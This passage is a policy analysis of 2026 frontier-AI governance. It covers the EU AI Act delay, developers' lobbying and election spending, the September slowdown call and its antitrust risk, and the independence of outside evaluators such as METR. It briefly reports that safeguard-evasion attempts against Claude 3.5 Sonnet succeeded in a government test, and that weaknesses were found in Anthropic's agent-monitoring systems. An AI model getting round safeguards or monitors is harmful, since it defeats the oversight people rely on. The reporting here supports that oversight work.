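The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for areas such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The general-purpose model rules stayed on schedule, apart from four extra months for existing systems to start marking AI-generated content. The delay therefore mainly helps companies that build or use AI for high-risk purposes, while people facing automated decisions about jobs or loans wait longer for protection. It does little to reduce the duties of OpenAI or Anthropic as frontier developers.

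### What Europe shows about influence

By January 2025, Mistral was the only European start-up that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025). European legislators had fewer AI jobs and less AI tax revenue to protect than California's, and they passed a broader law with much larger fines. This is consistent with legislators going easy on companies their economies depend on. But the EU also regulates privacy more strictly than the United States does, so it might have written a stricter AI law even with a large AI industry.

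Mistral's success also shows that a company can gain access without a reputation for safety. METR listed Mistral among the Seoul signatories without a safety framework. French and German leaders listened to Mistral and Aleph Alpha because they hoped the companies would become national champions.

Voluntary promises did not prevent a binding law in Europe. Legislators passed the AI Act after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the commissioner Thierry Breton announced a voluntary "AI Pact" in 2023 to cover the period before the Act applied. The companies had more success in reducing the Act's duties, but of these lobbying efforts, only OpenAI's paper is known to have relied heavily on the company's own safety work.

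The European and American rules are most alike in their methods, such as frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports, which companies helped develop. They differ much more in which models and harms they cover and how large their fines are. Company practice therefore seems to have had more influence on the methods governments use to regulate frontier AI than on how much of it they regulate. The evidence is limited, because the same experts and companies worked on both sets of rules, and the Commission has not yet fined a developer under the general-purpose model rules.

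## Whether frontier developers act as one bloc

In Europe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked legislators for several of the same changes to the AI Act, and all three later signed a code that Meta refused to sign. In the United States, alliances also shift from bill to bill. The table shows where six developers and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have stood on four questions. The firm invests in OpenAI and helps fund a campaign against strict AI laws. A dash means the position is unclear.

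| | State safety laws | Federal override of state laws | Outside audits | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Lukewarm on SB 1047 (2024); for SB 53 (2025), Illinois and Massachusetts (2026) | Against a ten-year ban on state laws (June 2025); for an override only with a strong federal law (February 2026); drafted a broad one (by September 2026); against a broad one (November 2026) | Endorsed SB 53 without them (2025); for them (2026) | For a slower pace (September 2026) |
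| **OpenAI** | Against SB 1047 (2024); for Illinois, against Massachusetts (2026) | For a federal law built on the states' (June 2026) | For, in Illinois (2026) | For a slower pace (September 2026) |
| **Google DeepMind** | Google against SB 1047 (2024) and Massachusetts (2026) | — | Proposed a standards body to test models (July 2026) | For, with details unsettled (September 2026) |
| **Microsoft** | — | — | Asked the EU to drop outside experts (2023); signed a code that mostly requires them (2025) | For (September 2026) |
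| **Meta** | Against SB 1047 (2024) and the RAISE Act (2025) | — | Refused the EU code (2025); promised voluntary audits (September 2026) | — |
| **xAI** | Neutral on SB 53 (2025) | — | Signed the EU code's safety chapter (2025); promised voluntary audits (September 2026) | For (September 2026) |
| **Andreessen Horowitz** | Against SB 1047 (2024) | For, through a group it funds (2026) | — | — |

Several of these positions are reversals. In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in slowing AI development, because the models of the time could not work coherently as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he thought the situation was "totally different". OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that frontier safety was a federal matter, but two years later it was asking states to pass matching laws.

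Anthropic changed its position on federal preemption more than once in one year. In February, Anthropic (2026) opposed overriding state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Critics thought the override in its draft bill did not meet that condition, and in November Amodei opposed broad preemption, as Mowshowitz notes.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It supports safety research, develops common practices for testing models and helps members share information about threats. Its founders also wanted it to work with policymakers, but its stated aims don't include supporting or opposing particular bills. Members would find it difficult to agree on a bill anyway, since Anthropic and two other founders took opposite sides in Massachusetts. The Forum could still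 affect the law without lobbying, because legislators may copy testing practices its members agree on, as they copied safety frameworks.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Anthropic reported $3.53 million for the first half of 2026, nearly triple its spending a year earlier, and OpenAI reported $2.22 million, nearly double. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. These figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article.

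Anthropic spent another $2.11 million on lobbying from July to September and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). That brought their nine-month totals to $5.64 million and $3.75 million. Both spent less in all of 2025. Each spent somewhat over $1 million in the first half of that year, and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that neither spent much more than $1 million in any quarter, so neither company's 2025 total can have been much above $3.3 million.

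Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That was slightly more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported combined. Small differences between companies' figures mean little because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying statute's.

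The filings list the subjects each company lobbied on, but not the position it took. Anthropic listed the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls and a bill to make data-centre developers pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI listed copyright, safety oversight, cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for companies that share information. A company that wanted a stricter law could report the same subjects and spending as one that wanted a weaker law.

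### Two rival campaign networks

Election spending shows the split more clearly. Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, supports a single set of national AI rules that would override state rules, according to Common Dreams' *Meta Drops $65 Million on Super PACs to Back Pro-AI Candidates*. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A few months later, two former members of Congress started a rival network, Public First, to support stricter rules.

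Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. In July, Anthropic gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The $40 million is about seven times what the company reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. The condition has a limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei also gave the network $1 million himself.

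The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV Profit. Sledge's count from election records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

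The race also exposed a division within OpenAI. The company supported audits in Illinois, while its president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to the group that helped defeat Bores. After employees protested, Brockman cancelled a second $25 million gift.

Meta also retreated, after putting $65 million into four political committees. Two of them refunded $25 million in July and August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" but did not explain them. Meta may have decided that AI money was hurting its candidates, or it may have had fewer races left that it cared about.

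### What the November results can show

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg reported. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and were likely to win anyway, so these totals don't show that it was better at winning elections.

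Sledge found that just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Some late spending went to losing candidates, including more than $4.1 million from Leading the Future for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. Crypto and AI committees had backed the losing side in nine of them. Her count combines the two industries, so it is weak evidence about AI money alone.

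The winning candidates supported by Public First included Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53. But candidates who favoured regulation might have won without the group's help, because Democrats did well across the country and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do more harm than good.

A winning candidate does not always support a donor's policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Access to legislators may be more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so 41 senators can block one.

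### The September call to slow down

The developers came closest to a common position on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan would place evaluators inside every frontier developer, have developers in democratic countries coordinate under an antitrust waiver, and seek agreement with China on limits.

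Amodei proposed that companies take longer to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He did not ask companies to stop training. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk.

Dario Amodei's supporters did not all endorse the same plan. Altman promised to adopt the evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and promoted his own idea that competitors should review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but said the details needed work, and he linked the essay to his proposal for an industry standards body. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's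 Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier.

President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days. But on 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board oversight and external audits. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it created no legal duty, and the terms Infobae lists do not limit the pace of development.

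### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that courts could condemn a joint pause automatically, without considering the companies' reasons for it.

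Safety might not be a defence under antitrust law, even if a judge considered it. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. A developer that stops work on its own after a model fails a safety test has made no agreement. If several developers sign a contract to stop together, the risk is high. Felstead thinks they could more easily defend an arrangement in which each signs separately with the same auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A pause is unlikely to last unless the companies commit to it, check on one another and penalise cheating. But each of those features would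 help a plaintiff prove they had an agreement.

Companies have much more freedom to lobby together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, competitors may jointly ask the government for a law even if their aim is to hurt a rival. In the first case, railroads had campaigned against truckers and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier truckloads. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid the campaign. The main exception is for a sham, in which a company uses a government process to burden a competitor without really seeking the result it asks for.

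Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can jointly ask Congress to impose a waiting period on all of them without incurring antitrust liability for the request. The doctrine would not protect a private agreement to observe a waiting period while Congress decides.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging an agreement of that second kind. They want triple damages and a court order ending the agreement. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait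 for one as evidence of intent.

The companies can answer that their leaders endorsed different ideas and that none of the statements set a common speed or date. But Lehane said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which is more awkward for them. Whether that work amounted to an agreement depends on what the companies discussed.

### The cartel charge

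A slowdown could be profitable for developers even if the danger is real. Suppose four developers each spend $12 billion a year on new models, mostly to avoid losing customers to one another. If all four halve their spending, each saves $6 billion and keeps its customers, who wait longer for better models. A fifth developer that didn't slow down could win those customers, so the four would want a law that applied to it too.

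Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes this kind of argument about the embedded evaluators, saying that Anthropic's decision to accept them becomes a competitive advantage only if governments impose the same cost on its rivals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August rate. The same amount would be 40% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, although a smaller company would presumably need a smaller contract.

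Amodei's reply is that government should be involved. He wrote that regulating all American frontier companies was the most effective way to set the pace, because regulation would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. Felstead agrees that a binding statute would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Informal White House approval would protect companies much less, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

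Government supervision would make a slowdown lawful, but the slowdown might still not be good for competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which supervised American airlines, kept new carriers out for decades. The effect on competition depends largely on the kind of limit. If every developer may improve its models by only a fixed amount each year, the leader stays ahead, whereas a rule that stops development at a set level of danger would probably stop the leader first. A company that wanted a cartel would prefer the fixed annual limit, so support for the danger threshold would be better evidence of concern about safety.

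### What unity and division mean for legislators

A united industry can head off a law more easily than a divided one, partly because officials find a voluntary promise more persuasive when more companies join it. The White House accord is the closest American developers have come to such a broad promise. It includes Meta and xAI, which had often stood apart from the others, and it could give hesitant legislators a reason to wait. But many of the Democrats who won in November had campaigned against the technology industry, and they have little reason to accept a promise made to Trump as a substitute for law.

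Division among developers also helps legislators. When OpenAI and Google objected to the Massachusetts provisions, legislators could ask Anthropic, which supported the provisions, whether independent evaluation was workable, and ask its rivals what Anthropic stood to gain.

This check fails when the companies share an interest. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for information sharing, and Anthropic wants a waiver for talks about the pace of AI development. These measures might make AI safer, but they would also let competitors have discussions that antitrust law normally discourages. No frontier developer has an obvious commercial reason to point out the dangers, so legislators are more likely to hear about them from customers, start-ups and antitrust officials.

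## How lawmakers can use company expertise without depending on it

Even critics of frontier developers accept that governments need knowledge the companies hold. People disagree about who should collect it and who should set the terms. Outside evaluators are important because the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own proposals all rely on them to check what happens inside a company.

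### When the developer chooses the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it next year. A strict report protects the public but annoys the company paying for it. Illinois has developers choose and pay their own auditors.

*Evaluator shopping* means looking for the evaluator most likely to give a favorable report. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any competent evaluator has a 70% chance of finding. If the state assigns one evaluator, the model passes 30% of the time. If the developer can try three and use the report it likes best, the model fails only when all three find the flaw, so it passes about 66% of the time even if every evaluator is honest. Anthropic's draft bill left this problem unsolved, and Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator a company picked would probably be the government's only source of information inside that company.

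Refusing developers' fees removes only some of the pressure on evaluators. METR takes no payment from developers, but it needs their permission to examine unreleased models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets.

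The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October gave METR more freedom than that. Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto publication, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

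Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on that tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid harsh criticism, even if it earns no fee.

OpenAI set tighter terms in the agreements it signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that they are short pilots and that none provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently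 fired said these conditions make it easy for the company to hide things. They are in a dispute with OpenAI, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

### The dispute over METR

Both companies chose METR, so doubts about its independence matter for any law that relies on evaluators. After Amodei named METR in September as a possible embedded evaluator, Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" in a post that Townhall quoted.

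*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) questions METR's independence from AI companies. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of these companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. METR also accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. With about 35 employees, METR is much smaller than Anthropic, which can end the arrangement at any time.

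The problem may extend beyond METR. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that calls for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found that many of its members share funders and former staff with one another and with AI companies. He asks whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement for oil companies.

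METR says that it relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. That rule doesn't cover investors. METR has received money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. METR's list of supporters therefore discloses at least one financial link of the kind Sacks alleged, but not the amount.

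A more widely read accusation concerns Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a post, seen nearly five million times, claiming that his Anthropic shares help fund METR through his foundation and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Protos did not verify the claim. The foundation's latest available tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, but it groups private investments together, so the omission is only weak evidence against the claim.

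Gyges suggests that Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the research organisation RAND, and that the programme gave METR $10 million. Part of this checks out. A grant description copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a $10 million gift to RAND in September 2025 for Canary, a project to test AI systems. METR had announced its own funding for Canary a year earlier, according to its *Updates*. But the grant description doesn't mention METR, and Gyges admits having no proof that the donor meant the money to reach METR.

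METR's published work is better evidence of whether these ties affect its judgement. In May, METR (2026) criticised part of an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. It dropped the complaint about presentation but kept the objection that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In March, a METR employee also found several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

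METR doesn't approve everything Anthropic gives it, but a milder bias is harder to rule out, such as reluctance to reach a conclusion that would delay a profitable model. The test in METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR could help outsiders decide by publishing the size and original source of each large donation, and by hiring an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, as Gyges proposes.

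The most direct test would be for a second team, with different funders, to assess the same evidence about both Anthropic and OpenAI without seeing METR's conclusions. If METR was consistently gentler than the second team on Anthropic but not on OpenAI, its critics would have a strong case. If the two teams usually agreed, METR would still have to persuade the public, whose trust Bak-Coleman thinks matters as much as actual influence.

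### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India shows that the way auditors are chosen and paid can matter a lot. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

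Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more honest under the new ones, so the difference came from their incentives, not their skill. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters.

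The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developer, on which two competent teams could honestly disagree. But AI auditors also answer some simpler questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and a second team could recheck those answers.

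### Paying and assigning AI auditors

Legislators could adapt the Gujarat rules, or combine parts of them with the licensing that the FRONTIER Act proposes for some evaluators.

| Arrangement | Pressure it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Public levy on developers** | Fear of losing a client's fee | Companies lobby over the levy, or legislators spend it on something else |
| **Random assignment** | Evaluator shopping | Too few evaluators qualify, or the draw picks one with the wrong expertise |
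| **Licensing** | Competition from incompetent or very lenient evaluators | Developers choose the most lenient licence holder, or officials threaten to revoke licences for political reasons |
| **Rechecks by a second team** | The temptation to overlook problems | The second team doesn't get the same access |

A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $65 million a year from Anthropic at its August revenue rate, and $500,000 from a developer with $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's share alone would nearly match the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. New York already charges large developers for its new oversight office. One danger is that companies gain leverage if they help negotiate the fees, as American drug companies do every five years with the Food and Drug Administration over the fees they pay for product reviews. Legislators could reduce that leverage by writing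 the formula into the law.

Random assignment needs a larger pool of evaluators than now exists. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers. If only three organisations can assess a frontier model, each will evaluate the same developers repeatedly. Random assignment would still stop a developer from dropping the strictest evaluator.

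An independent auditor also needs the right to see the evidence and publish its conclusions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate. A statute could require evaluators to disclose large donors who hold such shares. Lawmakers could also adopt the questions METR (2026) used to judge Anthropic's redactions, including whether the stated reasons are sound and whether the company's legitimate interests outweigh society's interest in transparency.

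### Private regulators with a public licence

Under Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance, the government would license private organisations to set standards and certify developers that volunteered. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits when customers misused their models. Private bodies can pay specialists more than a government can and revise standards faster than a legislature. Jack Clark of Anthropic helped develop an earlier version of the idea with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

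One objection is that developers would choose a lenient regulator, which is worse than choosing a lenient auditor because the regulator also writes the standards. One expert told Wei and colleagues that auditors attend the same events as company staff and may absorb their views. The researchers compare this with the financial industry before the 2008 crisis.

Under Ball's plan, the government could revoke a private regulator's licence for being too lenient, but it would first have to notice the leniency. An agency without the expertise to regulate developers directly may also lack the expertise to judge their private regulators. The plan's protection from lawsuits adds to the risk, because lawsuits put pressure on a developer even when its regulator is weak.

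### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test models without relying on a company's choice of evaluator. In November 2024, when both were still called AI safety institutes, they published their first joint evaluation, which tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports their finding that attempts to get round the model's safeguards produced "answers that should have been prevented". Government testers can therefore publish results that a company would prefer to avoid.

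However, the American tests relied on voluntary agreements, and CAISI's access still relied on them in 2026. A company that dislikes a finding can give less access next time. Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control. Apollo is an evaluator and would itself benefit from deeper access.

Britain's institute also started with a much larger budget than the American one. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute, a twentieth of what Anthropic's contract with Accenture costs in a year.

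Europe's AI Office has stronger legal powers but too few specialists. Founders Pledge, a charity that raises money for nonprofits assisting the office, says the office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards. One $500,000 grant went to FAR.AI, a research group developing tests for manipulation for the office. METR also has a contract with the office and receives money from Britain's institute. Governments without their own experts may therefore rely on the same small group of nonprofits that Bak-Coleman criticises.

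Governments could broaden who tests AI models by funding several unconnected teams, including some at universities. University researchers can also have conflicts of interest. Birhane and colleagues describe companies that sponsor doctorates and pay academics who continue to publish under their university's name. A law could give public testers the right to examine every covered model before release and let state legislators see the results in confidence. It would also need to require officials to explain any action they take based on a test, because secret findings would make it easier to punish a company for political reasons.

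### Rules for legislators and officials

Companies also share expertise with legislators through private meetings and draft texts. Wei and colleagues recommend more disclosure, although most of the experts they interviewed doubted that it would be enough. One thought that publishing records of lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. The European Commission's experience supports that view, because its published records let campaigners count companies' meetings but didn't correct the imbalance in access.

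If legislators had to publish any bill or amendment that an outside group gave them, the public would have seen Anthropic's draft without a leak, and might also know who asked California to remove audits from SB 53. Lobbyists could avoid the rule by making suggestions aloud, so sponsors would also need to record who proposed each major change. Some legislators would object that they can't negotiate if every early idea becomes public. Delaying publication by a few weeks would partly address this.

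Companies can also influence officials who hope for a well-paid industry job later, and limits on moving between government and industry reduce this influence. One of the experts expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. But banning officials from joining a regulated developer for, say, two years after they leave government would also discourage specialists from entering it. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest balancing such limits against the need for expertise, and note that better pay and working conditions could make public careers more attractive.

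Outside funders can also influence a legislature by paying for its technical staff. An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that companies may fund such posts because badly designed rules are bad for business. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. This could lead to better laws or weaker ones. Public funding would at least remove the suspicion that a sponsor had paid for favourable advice.

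Public-interest groups need access before a draft exists, when companies do much to define the problem. A government could pay for their places on advisory panels, or appoint a public advocate with staff who can check technical claims. These panels and advocates are of little use if they start work late. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society groups and researchers complained that the EU was setting up the AI Act's Advisory Forum slowly and secretively. There is also a risk that officials might fill the places with groups that share the same few donors. Wider consultation also takes time, during which the models keep improving.

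Finally, legislators can set dates for reviewing coverage thresholds so that companies don't benefit from outdated ones. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The FRONTIER Act's reviewer could raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a company seeking an exemption could lobby one official, while anyone seeking wider coverage would have to persuade Congress. A more even-handed law would let the reviewer propose changes in either direction and publish the evidence for them. The changes would take effect unless legislators voted them down by a fixed date.
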